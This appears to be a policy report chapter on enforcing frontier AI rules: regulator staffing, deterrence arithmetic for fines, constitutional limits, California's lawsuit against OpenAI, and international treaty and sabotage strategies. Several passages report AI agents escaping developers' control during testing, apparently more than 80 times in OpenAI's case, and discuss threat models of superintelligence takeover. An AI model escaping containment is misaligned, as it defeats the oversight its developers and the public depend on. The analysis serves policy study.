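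The EU's AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units that enforce the rules on general-purpose models employ 71 people between them and expect about 40 more posts in 2027, which would bring them to about 111. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 by 2030, according to Lawfare.

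Whether 40 safety specialists are enough depends on what counts as a new model. If five developers each released four models a year, the specialists could spend two person-years on each model. If every fortnightly update needed its own review, they would have less than four person-months for each. They would have less time than this in practice, because they also have to investigate incidents and answer developers' questions.

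The American government hires slowly compared with the pace of AI releases. It has recently taken about 100 days on average to fill a post, while OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 69 days after it gave its first partners GPT-5.6. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more at a private company, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously would raise CAISI's budget to $20 million, but its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million.

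### When breaking the rule pays

Suppose a developer could gain an amount *G* by breaking a rule. Officials detect the violation with probability *p*, and if they do, the developer loses the gain and pays a penalty *L*. On a purely financial calculation, breaking the rule pays as long as:

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*

The two sides are equal at the break-even probability:

*p* = *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

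If a developer stands to gain $10 billion, a $1 million penalty deters it only if the chance of detection exceeds 99.99 per cent, so in practice such a penalty never works. A $1.2 billion penalty deters it only if the chance of detection exceeds about 89 per cent, and a $30 billion loss only if the chance exceeds 25 per cent.

The table applies this to the maximum fines under current law, for the example company with $2 billion in annual revenue and for a developer with $40 billion. The percentages assume a $10 billion gain and a single violation.

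| Law | Maximum fine | $2 billion company | $40 billion company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million (99.99%) | $1 million (99.99%) |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million (99.99%) | $1 million (99.99%) |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $60 million (99.4%) | $1.2 billion (89%) |
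| EU AI Act, prohibited uses | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher | $140 million (98.6%) | $2.8 billion (78%) |

The main advantage of the European approach is that fines are based on turnover, so they grow with the company. The American state fines would scare a small firm, but they apply only to large developers, who could pay them with an hour or two of revenue. Fines for several violations at once would not be much more of a deterrent. Even a hundred fines of $1 million would deter a developer only if the chance of detection were 99 per cent.

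The formula also assumes that a violator who gets caught loses the gain, so it can understate the fine needed to deter violations. A developer that used a forbidden model to improve its next one might pay the fine and keep the improvement. Breaking the rule would then be profitable whenever *G* exceeded *pL*, and even if detection were certain, a fine below $10 billion would not deter a violation that gained $10 billion. A law should therefore let courts take the profits and order the developer to delete whatever the violation produced.

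Every fine in the table is far below $30 billion, but penalties can also cut a company's revenue. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model. If that model earned $10 billion a year in Europe, withdrawing it for a year and paying a $1.2 billion fine would lower the break-even probability to 47 per cent. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, some companies could lose the right to operate, which might cost a large developer more than $30 billion.

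Better detection can deter violations in much the same way as a bigger penalty. If a violation is worth $10 billion, raising the chance of detection from 25 to 50 per cent cuts the loss needed for deterrence from $30 billion to $10 billion. An extra $90 million a year for CAISI looks cheap by comparison, though money alone would not give its staff the right to inspect.

### What the formula leaves out

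A scandal may also drive away a developer's customers, investors and employees. This risk matters most to companies that sell to banks and hospitals, and least to a start-up that has not begun selling. Personal liability can deter in a way that corporate fines cannot, because shareholders pay a company's fine but executives must serve their own prison terms. The prison sentences in the Sanders-Casar bill would probably worry managers more than any number in the table.

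Developers may also fear the disaster itself. Suppose a company's owners think that breaking a safety rule carries a 1 per cent chance of destroying their $500 billion business. They then expect to lose $5 billion on average, whether or not officials notice the violation. With a fine of $1.2 billion, this expected loss lowers the break-even probability from 89 to 45 per cent. But it does not restrain owners who think the chance is zero, and they are the most likely to build something reckless, so penalties have to be large enough to deter them without it.

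Fines may not deter a company from building superintelligence. A company that expected to control the first superintelligent system might value it at trillions of dollars, and a court cannot collect more than the company owns. If the company lost control of the system, there might be no court left to collect the fine. Penalties are therefore useful for enforcing early duties, such as reporting a training run, while there is still time to stop the run, but they are a poor defence once the system exists.

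### Constitutional limits

American courts could strike down parts of an enforcement scheme even if Congress funded it well. The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make companies speak. Courts usually allow laws that require a business to state plain facts about its product, under a rule from a 1985 Supreme Court case on lawyers' advertising, but they are warier of laws that require opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech.

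A confidential notice of the size and date of a training run should survive that test. A duty to publish an essay on how a model might cause a catastrophe is more likely to fail, although a court may well consider biological weapons a more factual subject than hate speech. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI made a related argument against the disclosure duties in a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. It also claimed that the state would force it to redesign its Grok model to express Colorado's view of fairness, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*.

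Inspections raise a Fourth Amendment problem. The Supreme Court held in 1978 that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the employer refuses to let them in. It makes an exception for closely regulated industries, including mining, so mine inspectors can enter without one. In 2015 the Court declined to add hotels to the exception and noted that it had recognised only four such industries in 45 years. The exception would probably not cover AI developers, at least until a licensing law had been in force for some time.

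A warrant for a regulatory inspection is easier to get than one for a criminal search, because officials can rely on a neutral plan for choosing sites instead of evidence against a particular company. Shavit's random chip inspections would suit this rule well. Officials don't need a warrant in a real emergency.

Recent Supreme Court rulings seriously limit agency power. Since 2022 the Court has required clear authority from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic and political significance. In 2024 it ended courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, and ruled that defendants have a right to a jury when the securities regulator seeks civil penalties for fraud. An AI department that used a vague phrase about "precursors" to shut down a major product would invite a legal challenge. Congress should explicitly give the department the power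 to stop a training run. It should also expect officials to seek the largest fines in court, which will be slower than imposing them directly.

Trade secret protection limits what a regulator can publish more than what it can collect. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court treated a pesticide maker's confidential data as property. The government could require the data as a condition of approving a product, but it might owe compensation if it disclosed data it had promised to keep secret. A regulator can therefore demand a developer's test results, provided the law specifies from the start what will stay confidential.

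### Washington against the states

The states have passed most of the American rules on frontier AI, and President Trump has spent a year trying to override them. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous" would also lose access to part of a federal broadband programme. Under its founding memo, the task force can challenge laws that unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, are overridden by existing federal regulations, or are otherwise illegal (CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*).

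An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress passed a statute barring states from regulating airline fares, but no comparable statute covers AI, as Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* points out. The task force therefore has to win in court. The argument that state laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce got harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission tried another approach, proposing a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as overridden to the extent they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to displace state law.

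The administration has nevertheless got some of what it wanted without a ruling. The Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado, and in May the state replaced its law with a weaker one. In February the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill on frontier AI. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A state with a small legal budget may decide that even a weak federal lawsuit isn't worth fighting.

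Industry has a fair argument for a single national law. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said that conflicting definitions and duties cost small companies most and might drive some services out of a state (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). I find the association's estimate that pre-emption would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035 much less persuasive. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue its economist expects from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions.

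The danger is that Congress could cancel state rules and put little in their place. The Senate rejected a ten-year freeze on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. In September 2026, nearly half of the country's attorneys general asked Congress to regulate AI immediately without overriding the states, according to *AGs Push Congress To Regulate AI But Not Preempt State Laws* (Steele, 2026). Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objects even to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI."

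Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The original bill barred new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed overriding only weaker state laws. She would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Under her proposal, somebody would have to decide which law is stronger when, for example, a state law has a shorter reporting deadline but a narrower definition of an incident.

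Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That makes a bill like Trahan's more likely to get a vote in 2027, but they are four votes short of overcoming a filibuster, and Trump could veto whatever they pass.

### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, misled the public about its safeguards, and answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. According to the complaint as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026),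 OpenAI had admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI says that every major laboratory faces the same problem, that it has published detailed reports, and that it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

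The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once, the total would be $400,000. Courts can count more violations when a company has misled the public. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, because the company had sent so many misleading communications.

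The other remedies could matter more. Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and wants a judge to order changes to its practices, which could in effect set safety rules for one company. Public nuisance is an uncertain legal basis for such an order. California's courts have applied it to makers of lead paint, but Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply it to an opioid manufacturer. Even a win would take years, and a judge could not supervise OpenAI as well as an inspector who visits every month.

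Four days earlier, a coalition of online safety and consumer groups had sued five leading AI companies to stop further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Such suits are harder for private groups than for a state, because in federal court private groups must usually show an actual or imminent injury of their own, which is difficult when the catastrophe they fear has not happened.

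### Promises without a penalty

Trump prefers a voluntary accord to regulation, and on 29 September 2026 he signed one with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company is to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for safety, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). The accord is not legally enforceable, and by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

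In the formula, *L* is zero under the accord, so only reputation and fear of disaster discourage a company from breaking its commitments. The accord may still have some value, because an external auditor can embarrass a company, and a board that has formally accepted responsibility for safety will find it harder to plead ignorance in a later lawsuit.

Anthropic's experience shows how such promises weaken under competition. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). James Miller predicted this reasoning. Anthropic has a point, since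 a pause by one company might only hand the lead to a less careful rival. But developers are most tempted to cut corners in a close race, so the company removed the pledge where it was most needed.

OpenAI voluntarily paused some of its training twice in 2026, but only after its agents had escaped each time. The company also decided for itself when to stop and when to resume.

A law can make promises more binding. California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and Bonta's suit treats broken public assurances as deception. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less, unless legislators require minimum commitments.

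### Lobbying and capture

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. The most troubling evidence of it in AI concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, which Commerce Department agents spent months investigating for suspected chip smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department, according to a New York Times investigation that Lau and colleagues summarise. The department says it followed proper procedure, and the transfer does not prove that anyone gave in to pressure. But Commerce did not restrict exports to Megaspeed until 23 November 2026, nearly a month after the newspaper reported that American officials considered one of the company's former executives a Chinese intelligence asset.

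The decision to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5 also suggests that influence counted for more than expertise. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer reports that the outcome depended mainly on a struggle among White House officials, cabinet members and business leaders, including David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser. Since the initial decision went against Anthropic, this looks more like a government in which the technical office has no standing than like capture by one industry.

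Companies also spend heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025, began with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side of the regulation debate. Industry has still often lost public fights. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though Schruers's association had written to ask for a veto. Lobbying seems to work better on decisions that get less public attention, such as those made in an export office or over the details of a bill.

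A state whose budget depends on AI companies can become reluctant to act against them. AI-related companies attracted $366 billion in venture capital in California in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A governor who depends on that money has a reason to go easy on both companies. Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, perhaps because voters elect him separately from the governor.

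Some closeness to industry is unavoidable, because the people who best understand frontier models have usually worked on them. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led alignment research at OpenAI. A ban on hiring from the laboratories would leave the agency less able to detect their violations, so it makes more sense to limit what officials may do after they leave and to stop them working on a former employer's models. Congress could also require CAISI to publish its findings by a fixed date, with only dangerous details removed, so that an administration would break the law if it withheld a bad result.

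## International agreement and the incentive to break it

California can fine a developer, and the European Commission can make it withdraw a model from sale in Europe. Neither can do much about a company that trains a superintelligent system in a country without such rules and keeps it there, although the system would endanger Californians and Europeans too.

Some developers might move abroad to escape a ban. Richard Seed, an American physicist who wanted to be the first to clone a human, threatened to do it in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned cloning. A frontier developer would find this harder, because it needs a large data centre and export law could stop it from taking its chips. Rivals already abroad are a bigger problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if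 the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody else did, the next country would probably need a couple of years. Both estimates are rough, and rivals who learn from American models might progress more slowly without them.

### Wilson's treaty

Grant Wilson proposed a binding treaty on AI, bioengineering and nanotechnology in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*. Wilson, a lawyer then at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, thought in 2013 that only bioengineering posed an immediate threat of global catastrophe. He still wanted one treaty for all three because he expected the technologies to merge, and because a single treaty would let states add new dangers without starting fresh negotiations.

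The treaty would rest on the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a serious hazard before scientists are certain about it. Existing treaties vary in how strongly they apply this principle. The UN climate convention provides only that uncertainty should not be a reason for delay. World trade rules let a country restrict imports on incomplete evidence, so each country chooses its own level of safety. The convention on trade in endangered species is stricter, and its members "shall" favour the species when in doubt. Wilson wanted a duty like this, because an accident in the most careless country could harm all the others.

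A body of scientists, lawyers, officials and civil society representatives would review the evidence on each technology. If it found "reasonable grounds for concern" that a risk exceeded the acceptable level, every member state would have to take the measures the body prescribed. These could include a ban until researchers knew more. Developers who wanted to continue would have to rebut the concern. States could overrule the body only by a majority or two-thirds vote.

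Some risks are impossible to estimate even after a lot of research. For those, the experts would work out how to prevent an extremely bad worst case, and states would have to take those measures if the cost was modest. Wilson's example is a failsafe for any superintelligent AI that controls weapons. Stopping frontier training would cost far too much to qualify, so the experts would have to use another power he suggests, banning a technology until evidence shows that the danger can be contained.

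Under Wilson's proposal, laboratories whose work passed a set level of danger would register internationally, give notice of regulated activities and open their records to inspectors. They would also need secure buildings and strong firewalls. A laboratory that broke the rules would pay a substantial fine, and a government that failed to regulate its laboratories would be liable for any significant damage. Each state would allow only as many laboratories as its regulators could oversee. Few AI bills contain this sensible rule, which would give governments a reason to hire inspectors before companies built more data centres.

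Under Wilson's proposal, scientists would be trained in the risks of their field and would have to report colleagues' misconduct, as American lawyers must. Before they published dangerous work, a committee would decide whether the risks outweighed the benefits, and could make them remove sensitive details. Wilson had in mind the scientists who engineered a bird flu virus in 2011 to spread among ferrets. An American advisory board asked them to withhold their methods but could not force them to, and journals published the work in 2012. Redaction works better for instructions for making a virus than for an AI model, because a developer either publishes the model's parameters or doesn't.

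"Reasonable grounds for concern" is a low standard, and experts could find that it was met long before anyone had built a superintelligent system. But the treaty would leave them to decide what risk is acceptable, the same problem Posner's board had with "undue risk". Governments that disagreed about the benefits of AI would probably fight over who sat on the expert body.

Governments would first have to agree to create a treaty. Wilson and Baum (2013), in *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, considered several UN bodies as hosts and thought a new organisation might be best. They warned of "treaty fatigue", since some poor countries can't afford to administer more treaties and some rich ones dislike international law. They thought an imminent threat or a catastrophe might create the political will for a treaty.

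### A ban without inspectors

In the Biological Weapons Convention, states agreed to a ban but not to inspections. Members may not develop or keep biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Wilson points out that dangerous research usually does have a peaceful purpose, so the convention does little to prevent laboratory accidents. The convention has no formal body to check compliance. Members spent seven years negotiating an inspection system, but the Bush administration withdrew from the talks in 2001, saying the plan would be ineffective, harm biodefence research and impose costs on industry.

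The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a secret biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

A superintelligence treaty without inspections would have the same weaknesses. A government could describe almost any project as safety research, and an honest government would have no way to prove it was complying. Its rivals might then cheat simply because they suspected it of cheating. Bad inspections could be dangerous too. The Obama administration also opposed the inspection plan because it thought states could easily appear to comply while breaking the rules.

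### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development that borrows from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. A draft that Scher and colleagues published at MIRI in November 2025 is stricter than any law now in force and would last until superintelligence could be developed safely, potentially for decades.

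The United States and China would initially be the only members of the executive council. The council would act by consensus, and either country could veto decisions of the technical body that would run the system day to day. The technical body could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

| Training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
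| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approved techniques only, and written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from special exceptions |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The example company's run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would be 300 times the main limit. Between 50 and 100 models were already above that limit in mid-2025. People could keep using them but could not train them much further.

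The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because it would be extremely hard to prove in advance that a system could do this, the draft treats any unauthorised training beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors would then need to prove only that a large training run took place. The drawback is that the agreement would ban many harmless models, although the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

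Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared facilities and register the chips. The country would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

At the efficiency the paper assumes, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Ten such clusters, hidden and linked together, would reach 10^24 in about ten weeks. The paper concedes that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. But with present methods, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be far from superintelligent.

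Better AI methods could eventually force inspectors to monitor home computers, so the draft agreement would also restrict research. The authors call research bans "normally a bad idea" but think this one is unavoidable. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for governments to check through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

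A country that broke the rules would first face diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, other members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt its work. Members would also have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against countries that never joined. Using force against those countries would conflict with the UN Charter unless it counted as self-defence or the Security Council had authorised it.

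Negotiators would have to make sure that the council's consensus rule did not let a suspected country veto a surprise inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the suspected country has no vote, and the others can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters majority.

The draft acknowledges that governments do not yet have the will to adopt it and that the United States would give up its lead. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) makes the related criticism that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book that the draft cites as its starting point, argues much less fully for a treaty, or for acting now, than it does for the existence of the danger. Scher and colleagues do argue for acting now. They say that once a dangerous model exists, governments must control its use as well as its training, and that by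 then there will be more chips to find.

### Why states might cheat

Suppose two countries must each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is country A's payoff and the second is country B's. Higher numbers are better. The first table assumes that the winner could control the system.

| If the winner can control it | B holds back | B races |
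| --- | --- | --- |
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If country B holds back, country A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, and B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise alone would not change what either country does.

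The second table assumes that both countries think nobody could control the system. Winning the race is then worth much less.

| If nobody can control it | B holds back | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does better by holding back if B does too, because 3 is more than 2. If B races, A still does slightly better by racing, perhaps because it gains from the weaker systems it builds along the way. A's best choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks B is to hold back. If it puts that probability at *q*, holding back yields 3*q* on average and racing yields 1 + *q*, so A should hold back if *q* is more than 50 per cent.

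A real government won't be sure which table applies. If it thinks the system would be uncontrollable with probability *u*, and the numbers in the two tables are on the same scale, it should hold back if:

*u* × *q* > 0.5

A government that puts both *u* and *q* at 90 per cent should hold back, since their product is 0.81, but one that puts both at 70 per cent should race, since the product is only 0.49. Evidence that developers cannot control their models raises *u*, while a history of broken promises lowers *q*.

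The cut-off depends on the payoffs, which probably understate how bad a catastrophe would be. If racing alone towards an uncontrollable system scored −20 instead of 2, a government that fully trusted its rival should hold back once it put the chance of losing control above about 4 per cent. This is why people who expect loss of control to cause human extinction think a small risk is enough to justify a treaty, while those who expect only a damaging accident do not.

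Verification can help even when both governments believe they could control the system. Suppose inspectors have a probability *d* of finding a secret project in time for the other country to start racing too. In the first table, a country that cheats an honest partner then gets 4 − 2*d* on average, which is less than 3 if *d* is above 50 per cent. Inspections also protect the honest country, which gets 2 instead of 1 if it discovers the cheating in time. With both effects, holding back is the better choice if *d* is greater than 1 ÷ (1 + *q*).

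| Confidence that the other country will hold back | Chance of timely detection needed |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 50% |
| 80% | 56% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 20% | 83% |

Good inspections can therefore replace some of the trust that rivals lack. But inspectors must find the project before the system works, because later discovery would not take away the winner's advantage. As training gets cheaper and easier to hide, *d* will fall, and countries that had good reason to keep an agreement may start to break it.

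### Sabotage instead of a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using threats to discourage countries from racing to develop AI. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a country that bids aggressively for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by covert cyberattack and possibly by bombing its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claim that it already describes the position of the leading powers.

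In the first table, a credible threat of sabotage would reduce the 4 that a country gets by racing alone, without anyone having to sign an agreement. To keep such threats from accidentally causing a war, Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them. They also want countries to restrict terrorists' access to chips and models and build up their own chip manufacturing.

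An important weakness of the nuclear comparison is that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone would notice, whereas a state that sabotages a rival's AI project has to act before the danger appears. Its intelligence about the rival's software will be incomplete, so it may attack a project that was never a threat, but if it waits for proof, it may be too late. Sabotage may also only delay the project, because the target can keep copies of its models elsewhere and rebuild in a bunker that rivals can't see into.

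Thierer (2023) warned in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* that drastic attempts to control AI could create hostility between nations. He wrote the paper for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, after another writer suggested that governments consider airstrikes on data centres. A strike on an American or Chinese data centre would risk war between nuclear powers.

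The MIRI draft also allows disruption as a last resort, but it sets a limit in FLOP, so a country would know what to avoid, and it provides a procedure for settling disputes first. Under the sabotage strategy, a country's rivals would decide for themselves which projects were destabilising. The fear of sabotage might still make a treaty more attractive, because inspectors could show that a country was doing nothing to provoke an attack.

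### Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

| Agreement | How members check compliance | Main failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | International inspectors monitor over 700 declared facilities | India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have weapons outside it |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Members declare their stocks and factories, and inspectors visit | Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
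| Biological Weapons Convention | No inspection system | The Soviet Union ran a large secret programme |

Inspections seem to have made a difference. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed every stockpile they declared by July 2023, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably kept down the number of nuclear powers. But the world has survived the four extra nuclear powers that the treaty did not prevent, and it might not survive four failures of a superintelligence treaty. Scher and colleagues accept that these precedents show only that states can agree to such measures, not that the measures would work for AI.

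A treaty has to apply during training, as the MIRI draft does, because a finished model is harder to contain than a warhead. Large training runs are also easier to find than biological laboratories.

Past negotiators also designed treaties around what they could detect. The 1963 test ban allowed underground nuclear tests, partly because other countries had trouble detecting them. An AI treaty could similarly start with the largest data centres and cover smaller ones later, though this would give countries time to hide chips.

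The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I in 1991 after nine years of intermittent negotiation. It allowed hundreds of inspections in its first few years and required each side to give up more than 4,000 warheads. They agreed to this without much trust in each other, but both knew what nuclear weapons could do. Nobody has seen a superintelligent system, so governments would have to give up something valuable because of a prediction.

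Countries that sign an agreement might later change their minds. In 1922 the main naval powers agreed to scrap dozens of large warships, but Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. A country that left an AI agreement after a decade might have better training methods and would still have its chips, so it could develop AI much faster than it could when the agreement began.

### Objections to a global authority

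Thierer considers a global AI regulator unwise and unlikely to work. He argues that bans and pauses are futile because many countries would never give up a technology that their adversaries were developing. He wants the United States to keep talking to other governments while matching its rivals' capabilities.

This is good advice for a country in the first table. But if both countries follow it, each gets 2 instead of 3. And if nobody can control the system, matching a rival's capabilities increases the danger. Cold War governments signed arms agreements even while their adversaries were building weapons. Supporters of a treaty have to show that inspections can change the incentives, and they have not yet done so for small clusters and new training methods.

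Thierer also objects to the precautionary principle, which Wilson made central to his treaty. He argues that people learn by trial and error, and cites historians who blame regulation for slowing progress in nuclear power and aviation. He accepts precautionary rules for some serious risks, such as pervasive police use of facial recognition. Supporters can reply that people can't learn from an error they don't survive. That meets his objection for superintelligence, but not for the many useful models that a limit of 10^24 FLOP would also prevent.

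A treaty could also strengthen authoritarian governments by concentrating chips in a few places and tracking researchers. Scher and colleagues admit this but say the present course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligent system. This reply works only if somebody could control such a system, but their main argument for a treaty is that developers are not on track to learn how.

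Instead of a global authority, Thierer recommends constant communication between countries, voluntary standards and a larger role for professional bodies. MIRI also suggests starting with measures that build confidence and transparency, before governments are ready for strict limits. They therefore agree more about the first steps than about what those steps should lead to.

### Washington, Beijing and the United Nations

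The United States has taken that first step with China but opposes global control of AI. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. On 23 September 2026 Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the Council on the risks, the Associated Press reported. The Council can bind every country without a treaty, and in 2004 it ordered them all to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. But the United States and China can each veto its resolutions, so it is unlikely to restrict either of them.

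Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington that same week. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents. A few days earlier, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two governments had discussed AI during trade consultations.

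The agreement contains no limits on training or deployment. The White House announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) reports that China stressed human control of advanced systems, while Trump opposed new rules that might slow them down.

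It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report of 11 November by the Russian state agency Sputnik, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two countries had "begun that important work" by establishing the dialogue, but it mentions no meeting or result. Bessent expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This would be useful even without a treaty, because inspectors from both countries would eventually need to agree on what a test showed.

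Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit may already have achieved nearly as much as the relationship allows. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes him as saying that the United States leads in AI, but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Each side therefore still hopes for the outcome scored 4 in the first table.

The incident channel is more modest and more likely to work, because both countries would lose if either mistook a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects it to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

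Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal law. Even Australia, an American ally, heard about the Medicare breach only after 84 days. If an agent entered a Chinese system in the same way, Washington might not learn about it in time to warn Beijing.
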